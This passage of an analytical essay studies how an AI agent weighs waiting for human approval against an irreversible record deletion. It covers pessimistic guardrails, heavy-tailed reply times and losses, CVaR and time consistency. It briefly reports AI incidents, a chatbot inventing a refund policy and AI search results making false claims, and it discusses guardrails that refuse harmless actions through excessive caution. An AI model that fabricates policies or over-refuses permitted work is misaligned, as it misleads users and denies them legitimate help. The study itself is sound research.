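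The other version allows the data to change over time, as they do when an agent's own actions affect what it sees. A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and every more probable theory. The limit is the highest chance of harm that any theory in the set predicts. If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm stays below the limit for every action at every time.

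For the deletion, the 20% model stays in the set if *α* is 5% or less. If the 95% and 5% weights are the agent's priors, and the owner wants 95% confidence even if the 20% model is true, *α* must be below 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. The guardrail uses a limit of 20%, which is above the 12% break-even point, so it rejects the deletion. The agent can then wait or fall back without an answer.

This guarantee is better suited than the others to unanswered requests, because it doesn't depend on a reply. But it requires that the true theory have a positive prior weight and that somebody be able to calculate the weights. It also treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so it gives no protection if the estimated size of the loss is wrong.

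Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten possible actions. Hidden factors determined each action's average reward, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent played 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds each, and a game also ended if the guardrail rejected every action. With a small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

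The experiment is small and artificial, but it is evidence against assuming that pessimism beats averaging in practice. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories that fit all the data may still treat harmless actions as harmful. One solution they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, but this again requires someone to respond.

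### What pessimism costs

In the deletion example, pessimism is fairly cheap if the agent can wait before it falls back. The best plans under averaging and pessimism, with the example's usual reply times, are:

| Plan | Average cost if 0.5% is right | Average cost if 20% is right | Average over both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage below 95%: wait 2.75 hours, then delete | $1,312 | $14,738 | $1,983 |
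| Averaging: wait 10 hours, then delete | $1,467 | $4,117 | $1,599 |
| Coverage of 95% or more: wait 89 hours, then fall back | $1,859 | $1,859 | $1,859 |

The pessimist with high coverage pays $260 more per request than the agent that averages, and its cost is the same whichever model is right. A pessimist with slightly lower coverage is the least cautious of the three agents, because it drops the 20% model entirely while the averaging agent still gives it a 5% weight. Leaving out the model it should worry about makes this pessimist worse than the averaging agent.

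The set also depends on how the models are divided up. If twenty variants that put the chance of harm between 0.4% and 0.6%, each with a weight of 4.75%, replace the 0.5% model, the average chance of harm is still about 1.475%. But the 20% model now has the largest weight, so every pessimistic set includes it, however low the coverage. Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, splitting a model can also remove it from the set. With *α* at 3%, the 20% model is in the set, but splitting it into ten variants with weights of 0.5% each excludes all ten.

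The theorems still hold, because splitting a model lowers the prior weight of whichever variant is true, and the theorem then requires a smaller *α*. But 95% coverage has no fixed meaning until someone settles the list of models. An owner who sets a CVaR level can at least say what share of outcomes it covers.

Evidence can narrow the set of models. Suppose each request concerns different records with the same chance of mattering, and the person keeps replying that nobody needs them. At 95% coverage, one such reply removes the 20% model. At 99% it takes eight replies, and at 99.9% it takes nineteen. An agent whose requests go unanswered learns nothing from them about the chance of harm, so its set stays as wide as it was, and pessimism therefore puts the agents that get the fewest replies at the greatest disadvantage.

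Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They argue informally that moderate pessimism should still leave an agent better than many human mentors. A 99% pessimistic agent can act on any pattern it is at least 99% sure of, and they think people often fail to notice such patterns. That argument is more convincing for an agent looking for ways to improve its work than for one deciding whether to make a single irreversible deletion.

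The agent may also be uncertain whether the person will answer. Suppose it knows that the expected harm of proceeding is $10,000, as in the original example, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the person has left and nobody will ever answer. An agent that averages over both possibilities waits just under five hours and then deletes the records, at an average cost of about $3,200. A pessimist with a coverage of 95% judges every wait by the model in which no answer comes. Under that model, each hour of waiting costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so the pessimist deletes the records immediately, at an expected cost of $10,000, without giving the person any time to answer. If the 20% model of harm is also plausible, it immediately takes the $60,000 fallback instead.

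## Can averages be trusted when waits and harms are heavy-tailed?

An agent that uses plain averages can end up deleting the records at once, like a pessimist, but for a different reason. If a tail is heavy enough, the average is infinite, and even a finite average can depend mostly on outcomes the agent has never seen. This problem is mild for reply times, because an agent that can stop waiting never needs the average of the whole tail. It is worse for harms, because once the records are gone, the owner bears the loss, however large.

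### Infinite expected waits

Let *a* be the tail index of the reply times, so that the chance of no reply after *t* hours is (1 + *t*)^−*a*. If *a* is above 1, the mean wait is 1/(*a* − 1) hours, which is 2 hours at the example's index of 1.5 and 10 hours at 1.1. If *a* is 1 or below, the mean wait is infinite. The median wait changes much less, from 35 minutes at an index of 1.5 to 70 minutes at 0.9.

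The reply rate is now *a*/(1 + *t*), so the expected-cost rule still gives an ordinary plan, in which the agent stops waiting after 10*a* − 1 hours.

| Tail index of reply times | Mean wait | Best time to stop waiting and delete | Average cost of that plan | Cheaper of deleting now and waiting without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 hours | 14 hours | $1,656 | $2,000 |
| 1.2 | 5 hours | 11 hours | $2,465 | $5,000 |
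| 0.9 | Infinite | 8 hours | $3,841 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 4 hours | $6,944 | $10,000 |

An index below 1 causes no problem for the plan, because the plan ends after eight hours and depends only on what happens in that time. The infinite expected cost misleads only an agent that compares deleting now with waiting until somebody answers. At an index of 0.9, that agent compares $10,000 for deleting now with an infinite expected cost for waiting, so it deletes the records at once and pays over two and a half times as much as necessary.

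Assuming a longest possible wait doesn't help that agent much. If somebody is certain to answer within 30 days, the mean wait at an index of 0.9 is 9.3 hours, and the agent waits. If the limit is a year, the mean wait is 14.8 hours, and the agent deletes the records. The decision changes at a limit of about 43 days, and nobody is likely to know the real limit. The plan that stops waiting after eight hours costs $3,841 under either limit.

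A heavier tail makes the agent give up sooner and proceed without an answer more often. It proceeds without an answer in 1.7% of requests at a tail index of 1.5, in 14% at 0.9 and in 45% at 0.5. This is the right response to a person who often fails to reply, provided the estimate of the harm is correct.

Rising costs can make the average cost infinite even when the mean wait is finite. In the Electric Elves model, the cost of waiting grew exponentially. Suppose the hourly charge in the deletion example grows by 1% an hour, doubling about every three days. Exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline of any Pareto tail, so the expected cost of waiting without limit is infinite whatever the tail index. With memoryless replies, the expected cost would be only about $2,040. But the best plan hardly changes, with the agent waiting a little over 12 hours instead of 14.

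### Evidence from e-mail

The example's reply times are invented, and researchers disagree about how heavy the tail of real ones is. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, examined e-mail records from several thousand users and reported that reply times followed a power law, with a probability density proportional to 1/*t*. He explained this with a model of a person who always does the most important task on their list next, so unimportant messages wait until nothing more important is left. A list of two tasks is enough to produce the heavy tail. If the person takes tasks in the order they arrive, or at random, the tail is exponential.

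A density proportional to 1/*t* corresponds to a tail index of 0, not 1, because the chance of exceeding *t* falls one power more slowly than the density. Such a tail must have a cutoff, since otherwise its total probability would be infinite. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, accept that the model's exact solution has an exponential cutoff. The cutoff is 1/ln(2/(1 + *p*)) tasks, where *p* is the chance that the person picks the most important task rather than a random one. If the person picks at random one time in a hundred, that is about 200 tasks. Well past the cutoff, the reply rate is nearly constant, and it never falls below one divided by the cutoff. In the deletion example, an agent would therefore stop waiting for such a person only if the cutoff were longer than 10 hours.

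Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral, in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, analyzed the same records and rejected the power law. They found that a mixture of two lognormal distributions fit the reply times better, with one peak typically at about an hour and the other at about two days (a lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). They also pointed out that Barabási's analysis included replies sent within six seconds, too fast for anyone to have written them. Barabási and his co-authors responded that the short times have no bearing on the tail, and that telling the two distributions apart would require much longer records.

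Both sides had poor data for this question. As Stouffer and colleagues note, the records don't show whether a message is a reply. If one person writes to another, and the second person writes to the first about something unrelated three days later, the analysis counts that as a three-day reply.

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, but its reply rate also falls toward zero in the end. The dispute therefore matters less to an agent than one might expect. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied 187 million messages between pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. A lognormal distribution with that median and mean puts 91% of replies within a day. A shifted Pareto distribution,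 like the one in the example, needs an index of about 1.04 and puts 97% there. Both fit the published figures, and an agent could use either one in the deletion example:

| Plan | Average cost if replies are Pareto | Average cost if replies are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for Pareto replies: wait 9.6 hours, then delete | $2,700 | $4,350 |
| Best plan for lognormal replies: wait 5.3 hours, then delete | $2,830 | $4,170 |
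| Delete now | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Wait without limit | $19,300 | $19,300 |

Choosing the wrong distribution costs less than $200 per request, but using only the mean costs thousands, because an agent that compares $19,300 with $10,000 deletes the records immediately, even though half of all replies would have come within an hour.

These figures have two biases that work in opposite directions. Kooti and colleagues grouped messages by subject line, so two separate conversations with the same subject could look like one with a very slow reply, which lengthens the tail. They also measured reply times only for messages that received a reply, which leaves out the unanswered messages that matter most here. They found that people answer a smaller share of their messages as they receive more of them. Approval requests may also get quicker or slower replies than messages from friends.

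Some long silences may be only nights and weekends. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, studied the gaps between the messages a person sends, not reply times. They reproduced the heavy tail with daily and weekly cycles plus bursts of activity. Statistical tests rejected their model for one of 394 users and a truncated power law for 344. If replies work similarly, an agent that knows the day and time could predict part of what otherwise looks like a heavy tail.

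The tail also thins quickly as the agent observes how long one person takes to reply. The example's reply times can arise when each person's replies are memoryless but average rates differ between people. If the same person has answered five earlier requests in two hours on average, updating on those replies raises the tail index from 1.5 to 6.5, and the agent should wait 54 hours before proceeding instead of 14. An agent can therefore learn a lot about reply times in a week of ordinary work, but it may never see the losses that matter most.

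### Losses missing from the records

In the deletion example, the worst 1% of harmful deletions each cost more than about $4 million and together account for 40% of the mean loss. An agent that estimates the mean from records that include none of them will get about $304,000 instead of $500,000.

The underestimate carries through to the decision:

1. The expected harm of proceeding appears to be 2% of $304,000, or about $6,080, instead of $10,000.
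2. The agent stops waiting when the reply rate falls to $1,000/$6,080, or 0.16 per hour, which happens after about 8 hours instead of 14.
3. It proceeds without an answer in 3.6% of requests instead of 1.7%.
4. About one request in 1,400 ends in the destruction of something needed, instead of one in 2,900.

Records like these are normal. The chance that a sample of *n* harmful deletions contains none of the worst 1% is 0.99^*n*, which is 99% for one harmful deletion and 37% for a hundred. At a 2% rate of harm, it takes about 5,000 deletions to produce a hundred harmful ones. Most samples give a mean that is too low, and a few give one that is much too high, since a single $50 million loss among a hundred harmful deletions adds $500,000 to their average. An agent that learns from its own experience will therefore usually be too willing to proceed until it has a disaster.

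Stopping the wait too early raises the average cost of a request by only about $45, from $1,656 to $1,701, because the cost changes little near the best stopping time. This is a good reason to trust averages, but it weakens as the tail gets heavier. At a tail index of 1.1, the worst 1% of harmful deletions account for 66% of the mean loss. An agent whose records lack these cases estimates the mean at $380,000 instead of $1.1 million. It then stops waiting after about 10 hours instead of 32, which costs an extra $211 per request.

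### Caps

No deletion can destroy more money than exists, so a real loss has a limit and its true mean is finite. Chen and Wang raise this objection to infinite-mean models, but they answer that such models often fit the data better and that bounding the loss may give "varying or even misleading results". In the deletion example, the result does vary with the bound. The table compares the example's index of 1.25 with an index of 0.7, with a $100,000 minimum in both cases.

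| Largest possible loss | Mean loss, index 1.25 | Agent stops waiting after | Mean loss, index 0.7 | Agent stops waiting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $275,000 | 7.3 hours | $432,000 | 12 hours |
| $20 million | $394,000 | 10.8 hours | $1.4 million | 41 hours |
| $100 million | $429,000 | 11.9 hours | $2.4 million | 71 hours |
| $1 billion | $460,000 | 12.8 hours | $5.0 million | 89 hours, then falls back |
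| None | $500,000 | 14 hours | Infinite | 89 hours, then falls back |

At an index of 1.25, raising the cap from $20 million to $1 billion adds only two hours to the wait. At 0.7, the same change more than doubles the wait and replaces deletion with the safe fallback, because the expected harm passes $60,000 once the cap is above about $195 million. The agent's choice would then depend on a cap that it could not get from any record of past deletions.

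Owners can also choose a cap that suits them. A company with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, and Chen and Wang mention limited liability as one case in which expected utility stays usable. But if the records belong to customers, the customers bear any loss beyond that, and an agent that uses the company's cap ignores their losses.

CVaR doesn't help here, because it is infinite whenever the average is, and so is any weighted mixture of the two. Value-at-risk stays finite, at $269,000 for the 99% level and an index of 0.7, but it ignores the losses beyond that level. Chen and Wang list another measure, range value-at-risk, which averages the outcomes between two levels. Between 99% and 99.9%, it comes to about $1.2 million at the same index. Like a cap, it gives a finite result by excluding the extreme outcomes that make the average infinite, in this case the worst one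 in a thousand.

### How heavy real losses are

Several kinds of loss that resemble a bad deletion have estimated indices near or below 1. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. For operational losses at banks, which come from failures of people, processes and systems, they cite estimates between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight are below 1, but only two significantly so. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), using events from 2008 to 2020, found that cyber losses generally had an infinite mean, whatever the sector or category of risk.

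The usual way to estimate the index is Hill's method. It takes the *k* largest losses, averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the smallest of them, and inverts the result. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of *k*. An agent therefore needs about 100 losses from the tail to tell an index of 1.25 from 1 with reasonable confidence. Analysts typically use the largest 1% to 5% of a sample, so the agent needs at least 2,000 losses in total, or 100,000 deletions in the example.

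Larger datasets don't settle the question either. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, started with more than 132,000 cyber events but could use only 3,792, because most records lacked a dollar figure or basic facts about the company. In the information sector, the median of the 668 losses was about $38,000 and the mean about $12 million. Removing a single $5 billion loss lowers that mean to about $4.6 million.

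Whether to keep such a record is partly a matter of judgment. Peters and colleagues note that some of the largest reported amounts may never have become actual losses, which is a reason to trim them. They found that the estimated index varied greatly with the method and the amount of trimming. The resulting insurance premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable. If an agent derives its expected harm from such data, its estimates will vary just as widely.

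Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims to rank more than 150 events from 2020 to 2024, each affecting at least two organizations, by number of victims. They found a power law plausible, with the probability falling by a factor of five to seven for each tenfold increase in size. If that is the probability of exceeding a given size, the power-law index is between 0.70 and 0.85. They expect an event 100 times larger than the largest of that period about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. That extrapolation is reliable only if the number of victims is a fair stand-in for dollar losses and small and large events follow the same distribution.

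Unlike a single deletion, these events spread across many companies. Their tail would apply to an agent if one fault in widely used software made thousands of copies of the agent delete the wrong records in the same week. For a single archive, the losses of individual companies are the better comparison.

There is little evidence about AI agents themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and policy specialists, gives no tail index. It reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. It cautions that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst incidents grew more serious. In 2022 the typical story was an Air Canada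 chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

From this, Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the extremes. They add that agents' abilities change too fast for insurers' usual models, which are based on past losses. An agent that relies on averages has a problem when incidents become rarer but the worst losses grow, because its record improves while the part of the distribution it can't see gets worse.

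*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model, and this applies to all these estimates. A finite sample always has a finite average, but one can observe whether that average settles down as the sample grows. At an index of 0.7, the typical average keeps rising, by a factor of about 2.7 each time the number of losses rises tenfold.

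### The dismal theorem

Economists have had the same argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, about how much a society should give up today to make its future safer. He supposed that future consumption varies by an unknown amount, which society can estimate only from a limited number of observations. Even if the variation follows a bell curve, averaging over its unknown spread gives a distribution with a fatter tail. Weitzman also used a common way of scoring consumption, in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected value of one more unit of guaranteed future consumption infinite, so society should give up almost anything to get it.

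Part of this reasoning applies to the deletion without any special aversion to risk. Suppose losses are lognormal, so their true mean is finite. The agent doesn't know the spread of their logarithms, so it estimates the spread from its records and, using a standard prior, averages over the values it can't exclude. Its expected loss is then infinite, however many losses it has seen. Large spreads become less likely as the evidence grows, but the mean loss rises so steeply with the spread that they still make the average infinite.

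Weitzman got a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be. The answer depended mainly on that limit, for which there was almost no evidence. He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analyses of climate change were much less precise than they looked.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and zero consumption scores as infinitely bad. Otherwise, the expected values are finite and can be compared as usual. He also objected that such a score implies people would pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of total ruin. Real societies spend only modest sums on remote dangers such as asteroid impacts.

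His objection applies equally to an agent with an infinite expected harm. One billionth of infinity is infinite, so the agent would pay $60,000 to avoid deleting a file if deletion had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss with an infinite mean. Harsanyi made the same complaint about the worst-case rule. Chen and Wang illustrate the problem with the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $2 with a chance of one half, $4 with a chance of one quarter, and so on. Its average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. Scoring money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, makes this lottery's value finite, but other lotteries have infinite logarithmic value, and only a limit on the score rules them all out.

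Whether Nordhaus's or Weitzman's view fits the deletion depends on the tail index. At an index of 1.25, nearly any sensible cap gives a wait of 10 to 14 hours, so Nordhaus is right that the ordinary calculation works. At 0.7, the wait depends on the choice of cap, as Weitzman warned. The evidence on cyber losses points toward the lower index but is too weak to establish it, so it is prudent to calculate the decision under several caps and indices. If the decision changes, the agent doesn't have an average it can rely on.

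### Both tails at once

Suppose that reply times have a tail index of 0.9 and losses an index of 0.7, with no cap on either. Waiting without limit and proceeding then both have an infinite expected cost, so the agent can't choose between them by comparing averages. Chen and Wang propose ranking such options with a method adapted from economists' overtaking criterion. It matches the two options' outcomes in order, from best to worst, and adds up the differences in cost. Here the losses have the heavier tail, so the differences eventually all favor waiting, and an agent with only these two options would wait forever.

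A fallback removes the difficulty, because its cost is finite and the agent can combine it with a limited wait:

| Tail index of replies | Tail index of losses | Best plan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | Wait 14 hours, then delete | $1,656 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | Wait 8 hours, then delete | $3,841 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | Wait 89 hours, then fall back | $1,859 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Wait 53 hours, then fall back | $6,558 |

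The reply index affects how long the agent waits, and the loss index affects what it does when the time is up. Misjudging the reply index usually does little harm, and the agent can correct the error with experience. Misjudging the loss index can lead it to delete records when the expected loss is enormous, and it gets the evidence to correct that error only when the disaster happens. So the more uncertain the harm, the more reason the agent has to arrange a fallback with a known loss, even a large one.

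### Making the tail easier to forecast

If past records lack the worst cases, a developer can try to extrapolate to them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) builds on a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 for systems that handle far more inputs in use than anyone can test. The developer scores each test input by how close the system came to failing, which is informative even if it never failed. The developer then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line, and extends it to the rarity expected in use.

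The method works only if the true tail continues along the line, which it doesn't for Pareto losses measured in dollars. In the deletion example, one harmful deletion in ten costs more than $631,000, and one in a hundred costs more than $4 million. Extending a straight line through those two points implies that one in 10,000 costs more than about $10.7 million, but the true figure is about $158 million. Plotting the logarithm of the loss would give a straight line here, but only because the example's tail is exactly Pareto.

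A forecast also fails if the test inputs lack a rare, dangerous kind of case. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked toxic, scoring each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

They solve this by changing the system instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the tasks at random into a small set that represents testing and a large set that represents real use. They use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and train the system to reduce the forecast error. A system could make its forecast accurate by becoming as dangerous as predicted, so they correct a task's score only when the correction would lower it.

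They tested this in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on rare traps. In the password game, their training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while training the model simply to be safer cut it by a factor of less than 6. Their training lowered the worst-case risk about as much as the safety training did, with far smaller changes to the model's ordinary behavior. In the grid, it cut the error by a factor of 14, which was no better than ordinary training for higher reward, although it did better than ordinary training after they recalibrated both forecasts. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version improved the forecast by a smaller factor, typically about 3 in the one small model for which they give details.

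The models are small and the tasks artificial, but the approach suits part of the unanswered-request problem. A developer could score each simulated request by the probability that the agent deletes records it should have kept, then use a few thousand scores to forecast the worst score over a million requests. That would improve the estimate of how often the agent does harm, but not the estimate of how large the loss is, which depends on what was in the archive and who needed it.

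## Does a tail criterion keep to its own plan as the wait grows longer?

Even an agent with the right distributions for both tails can change its plan as the silence continues. A plan is time-consistent if the option that looked best at the start still looks best when the agent has to carry it out. *Risk averse stochastic programming* (Pichler, Liu and Shapiro, 2019) requires this at every later stage, given what has happened and what the agent has already done. It notes that the requirement is vague without a specified way to measure cost at those later stages. For an unanswered request, the natural choice is to apply the same criterion to the remaining costs.

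Expected cost passes this test because averages of averages combine. If *X* is the total cost,

E[*X*] = E[ E[*X* | what the agent knows after *t* hours] ]

In the deletion example, a plan that waits 14 hours and then acts costs $1,484 for the waiting plus 1.7% of the average cost of the final step. The final step that is cheaper on average after 14 hours of silence therefore also makes the whole plan cheaper at the start, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

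The worst-case rule combines in the same way, since the worst of several worst cases is the worst case overall, but it doesn't distinguish between plans with the same worst case. Suppose one possible future costs $100,000 whatever the agent does, and in another the agent can pay either $60,000 or $90,000. At the start, both plans have a worst cost of $100,000, so the agent may choose the $90,000 plan and regret it if the second future occurs. Working backwards from the last decision avoids this.

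CVaR doesn't combine across stages. Pichler and colleagues cite a proof by Kupper and Schachermayer that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of costs, only the average and the worst case combine this way. Choosing a different CVaR level therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the level is 0%, which gives the average, or 100%, which gives the worst case.

### The reversal

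Suppose the agent uses CVaR at the 99% level to compare two plans. Both wait 14 hours for an answer. If none comes, one plan deletes the records and the other takes the fallback.

| Final step | CVaR at the start, including the wait | CVaR after 14 hours of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $31,200 | $871,000 |
| Safe fallback | $74,000 | $60,000 |

At the start, the agent plans to delete the records. After 14 hours without a reply, it falls back instead. The second column leaves out the $14,000 already spent on waiting, but that sum is the same for both options, so it can't explain the change.

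The reversal happens because the worst 1% no longer consists of the same outcomes. At the start, the chance that nobody answers within 14 hours and the deletion then destroys something is 0.034%. Those disasters make up only about 3% of the worst 1%, and the rest is long waits that end in a harmless deletion. After 14 hours of silence, the chance of harm is 2%, so the worst 1% consists entirely of disasters. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a new piece of information is enough to cause a reversal like this. Here the new information is the silence, even though the agent foresaw it and knew its exact probability.

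An agent that keeps recalculating changes its plan well before 14 hours. At the start, its best plan is to wait 17.6 hours and then delete, with a CVaR of $30,100. After one hour of silence, its best plan is to delete 27 hours after the request, and after two hours, 35 hours after it. After about 2.3 hours, the fallback looks better than any plan that ends in deletion, and the agent calls off the job.

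Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, compare this kind of behavior to that of a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow. They call an agent naive if it picks the best plan at each moment without expecting to change it. In the deletion example, the naive agent pays about $11,000 per request on average, compared with $1,661 for the plan it started with. Measured from the start, its actual behavior has a CVaR of $62,300, which is twice that of the original plan and slightly worse than taking the fallback immediately.

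Recalculating can also make the agent wait too long. At the 75% level, the best plan at the start is to wait 14 hours and then delete the records. The naive agent keeps extending the wait and deletes them after 59 hours.

### Committing to the first plan

One response is to make the agent keep its original plan. Miller and Yang show how to find the best such plan using the reserve from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. They fix the reserve, solve an ordinary expected-cost problem in which only costs above the reserve count, and then search for the best reserve. This works because CVaR is itself a minimum over reserves, and the two minimizations can be done in either order. Their paper is about continuously adjusting something like an investment portfolio, but the same argument covers choosing when to stop waiting.

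For the deletion, the best reserve is $17,640. Waiting is free until the reserve runs out at 17.6 hours. After that, every dollar of waiting and every dollar of harm counts 100 times, so the weighting doesn't affect how they compare. Another hour of waiting would cost $1,000 and be worth about $800, so the agent deletes the records. If the reserve stays fixed, the agent has no reason to change its plan. The naive agent changes its plan because it chooses a new reserve each time it decides, and after 14 hours of silence the reserve it uses to judge deletion is $174,000.

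An agent can also commit to its plan by changing its risk level on a schedule. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes a two-stage problem in which the agent averages over the worst 10% of outcomes at the start and over all of them at a later stage, so that both decisions serve the original preference. In the deletion example, 1.7% of requests are still open after 14 hours, so the original worst 1% of outcomes is the worst 58% of those that remain. The CVaR of deletion at that level is $17,200, well below the $60,000 fallback. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) uses such schedules so that the software can store a summary of the past instead of the whole history.

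The benefits of a plan made in advance can be large. Miller and Yang tested their method on a one-year investment in a stock index and a risk-free asset. Buying and holding the index had an expected return of 9% (on a logarithmic scale) and a CVaR of about 32% at the 95% level. Their plan had the same expected return and about half the CVaR. It called for borrowing more to invest after gains and cutting back when losses approached a floor. A committed plan can therefore respond to events, but only in ways set at the start.

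For the unanswered request, however, commitment removes most of the caution that CVaR was meant to add. The agent deletes the records after 17.6 hours of silence instead of 14. At any level up to about 98.3%, the best committed plan is the same as the expected-cost plan, because every request still open after 14 hours is in the tail, where CVaR counts each dollar equally. An owner who chose a 95% level to prevent deletions without an answer would get as many of them as under expected cost.

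Someone also has to enforce the plan. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) observes that a buy-and-hold plan is time-consistent simply because it permits no later changes. An agent whose harness holds the deadline and ignores later recalculations is consistent for the same reason, even though its own calculation after 14 hours still favors the fallback by a wide margin.

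### Planning around later decisions

If nobody can enforce a plan, the agent can rule out any plan it would later abandon. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this in the 1950s, and later work treats the agent at different times as separate players in a game. In an equilibrium of this game, the agent has no reason at any moment to change its current choice, given the choices it will make later.

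Nutz and Zhang (2019), in *Conditional Optimal Stopping*, show what an agent can lose when it won't keep to its own plan. Their example fits an agent that counts only the outcomes in which it survives, like a company that ignores what happens after its own bankruptcy. The agent can stop at once for a payoff of 2, or wait for news that is equally likely to be good or bad. After good news, it can collect 10. After bad news, it can collect 3 or wait again, with an even chance of collecting 2 or going bankrupt. At the start, the best plan is to wait again after bad news, because the bankruptcies then drop out of the average, which rises to 7.33. But once bad news arrives, the agent prefers to take the 3, since waiting would bring only 2 if it survived. An agent that foresees this knows it will take the 3, so it expects 6.5, the average of 10 and 3.

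The loss is much larger in the deletion example. Suppose the agent can reconsider every hour. Whenever it stops waiting, deletion will have a CVaR of $871,000, so the agent knows it will choose the fallback. Waiting one more hour and then falling back has a CVaR of $61,000, because the chance of another hour's silence is always above 1%. Falling back now costs $60,000. The comparison is the same at every hour, so the agent falls back immediately, even though half of all replies arrive within 35 minutes. It pays $60,000 on every request, over five times the naive agent's average.

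Researchers also disagree about which equilibrium is the right one. The usual method works backwards from the last date and compares stopping now only with what the agent would do later. Jin and Yang instead reject a planned stopping time if, at some earlier moment, stopping immediately would beat every other stopping time up to the planned one. Their solution is the latest stopping time that passes this test. It is never earlier than the usual solution. In an artificial example with dates 0 to 5, the usual method stops at date 0 and theirs at date 4. Both methods give an immediate fallback in the deletion example, but Jin and Yang don't discuss CVaR, and the two methods aren't guaranteed to agree in other cases.

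### Applying the measure at every step

A nested risk measure changes the criterion so that it is consistent by construction. The agent calculates the CVaR of the last step, uses the result as a loss when calculating the CVaR of the step before it, and works back to the start. Pichler and colleagues prove that for stopping problems, the optimal rule under this measure is to stop the first time that stopping is at least as good as continuing. The same rule is still optimal at any later time if the agent hasn't stopped.

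The drawback is that caution can compound. Take the plan to wait 14 hours and then delete:

1. After 14 hours of silence, deletion has a CVaR of $871,000.
2. Adding the waiting gives $885,000 for the requests that are still open.
3. At the start, the chance of getting that far is 1.7%, so those requests fill the whole of the worst 1%.
4. The nested CVaR of the plan is therefore $885,000, compared with $31,200 when the agent applies CVaR once to the total cost.

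Applying CVaR once lets the adversary described earlier multiply any probability by up to 100, and applying it twice raises that limit to 10,000. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives an example in which an agent using nested CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

The result also depends on how the risk unfolds. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100,000 loss. If a single event decides it, the CVaR at the 99% level is $1,000. If the loss requires two independent events in sequence, each with a 1% chance, the nested CVaR at that level is $100,000, though the possible losses and their probabilities are the same. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) states that a nested measure can depend on more than the distribution of the final cost.

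*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) argues that nesting a risk measure can give a higher or lower figure than applying it once. For example, suppose a $100,000 loss is certain in 10% of cases and has a 4-in-9 chance in the rest, so its overall chance is 50%. At the 50% level, CVaR applied once is $100,000, but nested CVaR is about $91,000.

If the agent reconsiders every hour, nesting has the same effect as equilibrium planning in the deletion example. The chance of another hour's silence always exceeds 1%, so the agent acts as if nobody will ever answer and takes the fallback immediately. At the 75% level, it does something more dangerous and deletes the records at once, because deletion has a CVaR of $40,000, which is less than the fallback's, and waiting an hour first would raise the total to $41,000. The committed plan at the same level gives the person 14 hours to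 answer.

Caution also shortened the wait in an experiment by Pichler and colleagues, who calculated when to cash in an option on five stocks, with 25 possible dates. A rule that gave some weight to the worst outcomes led to cashing in earlier than a rule based on averages, giving up some of the highest profits for less risk.

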